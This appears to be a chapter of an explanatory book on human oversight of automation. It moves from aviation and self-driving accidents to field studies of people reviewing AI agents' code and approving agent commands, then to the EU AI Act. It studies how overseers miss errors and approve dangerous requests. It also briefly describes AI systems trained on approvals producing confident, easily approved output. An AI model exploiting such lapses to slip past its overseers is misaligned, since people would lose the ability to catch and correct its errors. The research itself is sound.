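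Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. When the nose pointed too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure this angle. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. A pilot could counter this with a thumb switch on the control column, but if the sensor was still wrong, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

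On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped an automatic system from pushing the nose down. This didn't work against MCAS, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. MCAS had to operate while the pilot was pulling back, so its designers disabled the switch under the cockpit floor that would have cut it off. Pulling back would stop a faulty autopilot but not a faulty MCAS, and nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots which one was moving the stabilizer. Barshi and colleagues group the problem with mode errors. A designer with the diagram could predict the aircraft's behaviour completely, but a pilot who hadn't heard of MCAS could not.

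In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots as the backup. It assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the crew would notice the nose going down and correct it, and that if MCAS kept activating, they would switch off the motor that moved the stabilizer. According to the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020, federal guidelines were based on pilots responding to this condition within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

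The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the assessment in 2019 and also found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by making the stabilizer move in a simulator, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause this in flight. The test pilots therefore had to deal only with the stabilizer, without the other warnings that the faulty sensor would produce for a real crew.

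On Lion Air 610, those warnings began before MCAS activated. The captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, started at liftoff and continued for the rest of the flight. Within seconds, other alerts indicated that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer had trouble finding it. Barshi and colleagues think fear and stress had probably reduced the pilots' ability to reason, although the voice recording can't confirm this.

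The crew then retracted the flaps, as is normal after takeoff, not knowing that this would allow MCAS to operate. When the nose went down, the captain extended the flaps again and MCAS stopped. The flaps later came back up, but the reason isn't clear from the recording. The captain countered 21 activations with his thumb switch without mentioning it to the first officer, and may not have been fully aware of doing it. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the switch too little, and the aircraft dived.

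The Lion Air pilots couldn't have looked up MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual. After their crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault, so the Ethiopian crew had guidance that the Lion Air crew had lacked. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabilizer's motor, but the engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the wheel that moves the stabilizer by hand. Flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling a human backup which switch to use was evidently not enough in those conditions, although slowing the aircraft might have made the wheel easier to turn.

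Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and poor communication between the pilots. Ethiopian investigators concentrated on MCAS, and the NTSB objected that they had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. This is another case of the stop-rule problem, since the two bodies examined the same six-minute flight and disagreed about how much the pilots' actions explained the crash.

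The American criminal cases concerned what Boeing had told the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the company's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The government later accused Boeing of breaking its agreement, then reached a new one with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025.

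Air France flight 447 shows how pilots can fail to take over safely from automation even when the original fault is brief. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors, and at 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected. Accurate speed readings returned within about a minute. But the copilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall, and that the stall warning may have misled them. The warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and resumed when the pilot lowered the nose, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, seemed to cause the stall. A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, but prosecutors appealed, which led to a second trial in 2025.

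### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A woman sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car detected before the impact:

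| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
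| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gently |

The software discarded its record of an object's movement whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as newly detected and never identified her steady path across the road. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

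Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was supposed to take control during that second, but the system didn't alert her. If the system then couldn't avoid a crash without exceeding its braking limit, it would only slow the car gently. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three.

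The operator could not have saved Herzberg by acting only as a backup. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from her. It needed about 68 feet to stop, based on the Tempe police's estimate of how hard it could brake on that road. That would have left the operator less than a tenth of a second to react, far less than drivers needed in the takeover experiments.

The operator had a much better chance of preventing the crash as a monitor. When the car first detected Herzberg, she was 350 feet ahead on a lit road, with nothing blocking the view. At the car's speed, an operator who saw her then could have waited about four seconds before braking and still stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

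The operator's personal phone was playing a television show throughout the trip, according to the streaming service's records. A camera inside the car showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed that she hadn't touched it in the last 19 minutes.

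Her job had become harder five months earlier. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed the tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). A second person can help watch the road, and an operator would probably be embarrassed to watch a television show in front of a colleague.

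By the night of the crash, the Uber operator had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in automated mode. Such repetition was likely to produce the lapses that laboratory researchers have found in people who watch reliable automation. Uber asked operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but seldom checked whether they did. Managers usually looked at the in-car videos only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. These figures don't show how common phone use was, because Uber kept no record of the checks that found nothing.

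The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, Uber should have expected it from any operator. But complacency alone doesn't explain why she started a television show before leaving the garage, breaking a rule she knew.

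Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited its cars to 25 mph. None of these changes depended on finding more conscientious operators. In the company's own simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

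The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, but prosecutors had to decide whether to charge anyone. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

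The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position Vasquez was in a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, this protects the technology and its makers at the person's expense. Elish developed the idea from Three Mile Island and Air France 447, and also discussed the Tempe crash.

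The idea explains why a company might keep an operator who adds little to safety. If a car has nobody in the driver's seat, its maker is the obvious party to sue or prosecute after a crash. If somebody is there, lawyers can argue that this person should have prevented the crash, which can benefit the company even if it didn't keep the operator for that reason.

"Barely under their control" describes the Lion Air pilots well, because they were fighting software that nobody had told them about. It fits Three Mile Island less well, because the operators there had plenty of control but used it based on a wrong mental model of the plant. Vasquez had a working brake and about four seconds to use it, but she did not control the software, the staffing or how many hours Uber expected one person to watch a car drive itself. It seems fair to hold her partly responsible for not watching, but harder to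 justify criminally charging only her.

A civil jury can assign each party a share of the responsibility. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, but he testified that he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake.

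In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found in August 2025 that McGee was 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but a higher court could still change it.

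McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road while an automated system drove. McGee was a customer, and the product's name and advertising may have encouraged him to trust it, while Vasquez was employed to watch for the system's failures. A jury might put more of the fault on her than on him for that reason, but it might also consider that Uber, her employer, decided how many people sat in the car and whether anyone checked on them. Tesla had no such control over McGee. No court determined Uber's percentage of the fault, because the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

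The Miami jury put twice as much of the fault on the driver as on the manufacturer, so the verdict doesn't refute Elish, but it does show that the driver need not bear all of the fault. The percentages are the jury's judgement about responsibility, and a designer can't use them to work out how much each party's behaviour contributed to the risk.

### Rescues

On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, about four minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing, cutting wires and fuel lines. The aircraft's monitoring system produced 43 messages about failed or degraded systems. The crew had to respond to each one, and took about 50 minutes to work through them.

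The pilots decided against following messages to move fuel between tanks because they couldn't tell which parts of the fuel system were still intact. The computer program they used to calculate whether they could land gave no answer at first. After they corrected the assumptions about a wet runway, it predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. They landed 1 hour and 45 minutes after the engine burst, and nobody was hurt.

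The operators at Three Mile Island had also faced a great many alarms at once, but the Qantas crew had several advantages. Their messages came with procedures attached, and the autopilot could hold the aircraft steady while they thought. The cockpit also had five pilots instead of the usual three, because one captain was assessing the flight's captain and another was supervising the assessment. The crew's success owed as much to the partnership between people and automation as to human skill, and a crew of two might have found the emergency much harder to handle.

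Qantas 32 has an official report because an engine exploded, but smaller rescues seldom get one. Airlines have put trained observers in the cockpit to find out what crews do on ordinary flights. A working group of FAA and industry specialists used these observations in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) and reported that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. The group concluded that pilots regularly reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

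At that rate, crews would handle about 200,000 malfunctions in a million flights. Most would be minor, and many aircraft would have landed safely even if the pilots had done nothing. Suppose that one malfunction in 1,000 was serious enough to destroy the aircraft without a good response, and that one aircraft in the million flights crashed because its crew responded badly. The crews would have saved 199 of the 200 aircraft in danger, but the accident file would contain only the crash. The observations don't measure the proportion of malfunctions that are serious, and pilots may be more careful with an observer behind them.

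### What gets into an accident file

When a person backs up an automated system, an accident happens only if the automation fails and the person does not recover from the failure. Nearly every accident report on such a system will therefore describe someone who failed to prevent the accident. Suppose the automation fails 1,000 times. If operators recover from 990 of the failures, there will be ten accidents, and if they recover from only 500, there will be 500. Every accident will include a human failure in both cases, so the percentage of accidents that include one does not measure how good the operators are.

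Many figures on human error count accidents but not the times people prevented them. In testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe crash, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 directly to human error. That may well be true, but the count leaves out every time a driver braked for a child or steered around a fallen branch. The FAA's figure for errors in flying by hand has the same gap, because it comes only from accidents.

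Hindsight bias and stop rules add to the overcount of human error. Recordings often capture an operator's last actions, but the decision to remove a second operator leaves much less evidence. The NTSB traced that decision in its Tempe investigation, but a police form for an ordinary crash may have little room for anything but the driver's actions.

Accident files also leave out most human errors, since the great majority do no harm, and they leave out the crashes that machines prevent. A driver whose car brakes by itself to avoid a cyclist usually doesn't report it. Crews may also have caused some of the problems they solve so well. The gaps in accident files therefore don't show that people are excellent backups. To compare people with machines fairly, a researcher would need to count faults of a given kind, including those that did no harm, and find out who or what dealt with each one.

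The crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed did not know how another crew had saved the same aircraft the evening before. The earlier crew was flying from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. The stick shaker went off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot was also travelling in the cockpit. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer's motor, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the disagreement between the instruments, but not the stick shaker or his use of the switches. Engineers worked on the faults he had listed and returned the aircraft to service before the next morning's flight.

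## Field studies of people overseeing AI systems

Someone overseeing an AI system usually has to read what it has produced, such as a diagnosis, a letter or 60 lines of code, whereas a boiler operator can tell from one gauge whether the temperature is right. Often there is no fixed correct procedure to compare the output with. Two good programmers can solve the same problem in different ways, so a reviewer can't reject code merely because it looks unfamiliar.

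In other respects, overseeing an AI system resembles working in a control room. The system is right most of the time, and the person has other work to do. Overseeing can even be easier, because the person doesn't have to check written work immediately. A reviewer can leave code until the morning, test it, and often remove it if it causes trouble later. Much of this advantage disappears when an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, acts directly on live files or accounts faster than anyone can check.

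The biggest difference is probably volume, since one person can set many agents to work at once. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 20 seconds on each would need about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to read them all. Anyone overseeing agents on that scale has to read a sample or let another program choose what to read.

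### A company that doubled its output of code

Software companies provide some of the best field data because their tools record who wrote each change to a program and who reviewed it. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each person's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months, to account for other influences on output.

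The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, although the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, an increase by a factor of 1.46. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many.

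The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half of pull requests continued to receive an approval with no comment.

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, so the number reviewed by a person rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but roughly doubled their approvals without comments.

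Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so the figures don't prove that they became careless. Developers also didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about the reviewing, because someone has to notice a defect before undoing the change that caused it, and people who look less closely may notice fewer. Human reviewers at this company may also never have caught many serious defects, or the AI reviewer may have caught the ones they now missed.

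The company is an unusual case because it gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, but public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments. The paper notes that maintainers may read a change without leaving a record.

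*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Over time, reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds, and the rate for other pull requests fell close to the rate for AI-written ones. This wider decline looks more like a shortage of time than too much trust in AI, which alone should not have reduced comments on colleagues' code. However, the method may have missed some AI-written code and counted it with the rest.

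Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not solve the shortage. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers thought AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, has dropped human review and includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions to agents.

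### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Pull requests show what happens after an agent has finished, but Anthropic has also published data on what people do while its coding agent, Claude Code, is working. Users can approve each action or let it continue without asking for approval.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions that Anthropic released in February 2026. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and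 stepping in when something goes wrong.

On that reading, experienced users have moved from partner to monitor. This may be sensible, since it saves them from approving hundreds of harmless steps. But the figures don't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they let pass. People who use a tool 750 times may also differ from those who give up after ten, so experience alone may not explain the change.

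Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from August, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company suggests that many of them click without reading, but an approval rate can't show this by itself. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, an overseer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%, a higher rate than these users. A researcher has to know which requests deserved a refusal to tell a careful overseer from a careless one.

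Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request on the tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

The company also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky. It blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

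Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. The comparison also leaves out how often the people and the classifier blocked harmless commands, which matters when choosing between them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests before seeing the dangerous command may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The drop from 17% to 5% therefore doesn't establish that any individual became less attentive, although it resembles a vigilance decrement.

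The company found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. An AI model judged the harm, and users were not assigned to the two modes at random.

People behave differently when the agent shows them a plan. They reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people will stop and think when they have a real choice to make. A request to run one command gives them much less to think about. The 39% is not the share of plans in which they find errors, because users can also reject a sound plan that isn't what they wanted.

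### An experiment on work that looks finished

Field data seldom show what a person failed to notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this in a laboratory experiment. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a hidden error that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

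Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the error in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the required tests, but much of it could not have found the error. In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

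In 23 tasks participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. To check effectively, participants needed an idea of what might be wrong, which is part of a good mental model. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

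The researchers also examined whether an obvious failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the error came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Extra care may wear off after a single success, but only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed hidden errors about as often before seeing an obvious failure as after it.

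Feedback was followed by a larger improvement. Halfway through, participants learned how well their first three solutions had worked. They had fixed 28% of the hidden errors before that, and they fixed 51% afterwards. More of their checks targeted something that could go wrong, and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant said the first results had made them think there might be a trap. People who review code at work seldom learn so quickly what they have missed.

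The tasks took minutes rather than days, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The hidden errors also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the errors in the billing task and 8% in another, so the overall fix rate of 39% is weak evidence of how many errors people would miss in other code.

### Doctors working without their AI

None of the studies above shows whether people who work with AI lose the skill to do the job alone. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations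 but not others, depending on the date.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the program arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterward. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

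The doctors may have become used to waiting for the program to mark growths, and so searched less actively on days without it. But this was an observational study, and other things could have changed between the two periods. The centres carried out about 1,380 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors seem to have been much busier. Even with the program, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the original rate. Since such programs usually help doctors find more, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they couldn't rule out this explanation.

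Three months is also a very short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. A change in habits seems more likely, and the old habits might return quickly once the program was gone. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the program, then test both groups without it several times over the following year.

These doctors were partners rather than monitors, because they still did every examination themselves. If the loss is real, sharing the work with a machine didn't prevent it. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial also had many sessions without AI, but the trial didn't test whether their unaided reading got worse.

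### Whether overseeing erodes the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. A good overseer needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject, and people who hand their work to an agent get less practice in all three. The agent also produces more than they can follow and keeps asking for permission, until they approve its requests out of habit. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they have little reason to change.

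AI systems add a danger that Bainbridge did not have to consider, because developers often train them on users' reactions. A tired user may approve a confident summary without examining it, and a system trained on such approvals will tend to produce more confident summaries. This makes the next user's job harder, since confident summaries are easier to approve without examination. None of the studies described here tested this.

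The evidence for the rest of the argument is mixed, partly because "erosion" can mean a lasting loss of skill or only a lack of time or rest. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study may have been as skilled as before but had half as much time for each pull request. If so, the company could restore the old standard by hiring more reviewers. Restoring it would be harder if the existing reviewers had forgotten how to read code. The testers who approved dangerous commands may also have needed only a break. The colonoscopy study bears most directly on whether a loss continues after the task ends, but its design is the weakest for showing what caused the change.

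In *Looks Fine to Me*, people became better at overseeing the agent within one session, after someone told them how they had done. This also counts against a strong version of the claim that overseeing wears people down. Perhaps it does so mainly when they never find out what they missed, as in most jobs where failures are rare or hidden. If so, the problem lies in how organisations arrange the work, which they could change.

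Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise during a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Anthropic's experienced users had changed how they worked, although nobody knows whether this helped them catch more mistakes.

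### Redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell and colleagues address some of their proposed remedies to the people who build agents. A program could ask users to record their own opinion before it shows the agent's. It could require separate confirmation before a serious step, or let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all of it for review. Software could check whatever needs no judgement, leaving the person fewer decisions.

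Others are for employers, who could limit the length of sessions, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, like Bainbridge's spells of manual control. The person who approves the agent's work should not benefit from its approval. Employers should also stop rewarding people for sheer output, which is how the company with the doubling target measured success.

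These remedies take time, which reviewers lack. Forming an opinion before seeing the agent's answer can take nearly as long as doing the work unaided. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests as before can't do this for each one, so somebody has to choose which cases deserve it.

Employers could test whether a remedy works by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. This avoids the problem with approval rates, because the employer knows which items should have been refused. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance, and that any measure loses value once people work to satisfy it.

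In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) applied research on work design, which studies how the content and organisation of work affect the people doing it, to the job of overseeing AI. They held four workshops with 12 people who had marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

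Most participants began by re-marking every answer themselves. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One had a better time by looking for students the system might have failed unfairly. This gave the participant a purpose the machine did not already serve and made the task small enough to finish.

Faas and colleagues organised their recommendations around the SMART model of good work (stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable). They say overseers should have varied and worthwhile things to check, an understanding of both the system and their role, some choice over method and timing, contact with colleagues, and a manageable load. The workshop groups designed screens that collected borderline cases in one place, let people sort the answers, and showed how certain the system was. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers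 with other markers.

Some of these ideas have drawbacks. Giving the system a friendly character might make the work less lonely, but the researchers note that it could bias the overseer in its favour. Two groups left out the button for accepting an individual mark, so that nobody would feel obliged to go through every answer. Doing nothing then counts as approval, as at step six on Sheridan's scale, so a mark on an answer that nobody has opened is treated the same as one that somebody has checked and left unchanged.

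In the workshops, 12 people described what they disliked about the task and what they thought would help. The researchers did not test whether people using the new screens would find more errors, and making the job more enjoyable doesn't necessarily make it safer. Still, employers may find it hard to keep capable people in a job that makes them feel useless.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in education, recruitment and the courts. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts. Providers can build the measures into the system or specify them for the organisation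 that will use it.

To the extent appropriate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people rely on the same poor photograph.

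The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the tests were incomplete and still trusted code that passed them. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, a warning was less effective than seeing the aid make mistakes. An organisation that takes the requirement seriously would therefore tell its overseers about the bias and also let them practise on real errors.

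These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them that summer. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as marking exams, and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, many agents may fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that writes code for an ordinary business, for example, might not be high-risk. They also think the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems whose purpose is to work largely without people.

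### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared what they required of people with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, even if that person has no real chance of noticing a bad recommendation.

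The danger is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green is concerned with an earlier step, the decision to use the machine. Officials might reject the machine as too unreliable if they believed nobody would catch its errors, but the promise of oversight removes that reason to reject it.

Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

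Oversight arguably fails under particular conditions, which organisations can change. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues, who argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, know enough about the situation, control their own conduct and have the right intentions. A reviewer with 15 seconds per answer doesn't know enough about the situation, and more time would help. But meeting all four requirements may cost more than the automation saves, and an organisation under pressure will be tempted to keep the overseer without meeting them.

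Johann Laux, a legal scholar, has the same doubts about human overseers. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he proposes designing the surrounding institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit and check their officials. Laux partly agrees with Green, but he wants to make human oversight more trustworthy, whereas Green doubts that oversight can justify using a system.

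On paper, Article 14 itself provides another answer to Green's objection, because it requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively". A system that nobody can oversee would therefore break the law rather than gain legitimacy from it. In practice, this depends on what regulators accept as proof. If they accept a stop button and a page of instructions, Green's objection still holds. They could instead ask what share of planted errors the overseers catch under normal working conditions, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure this.
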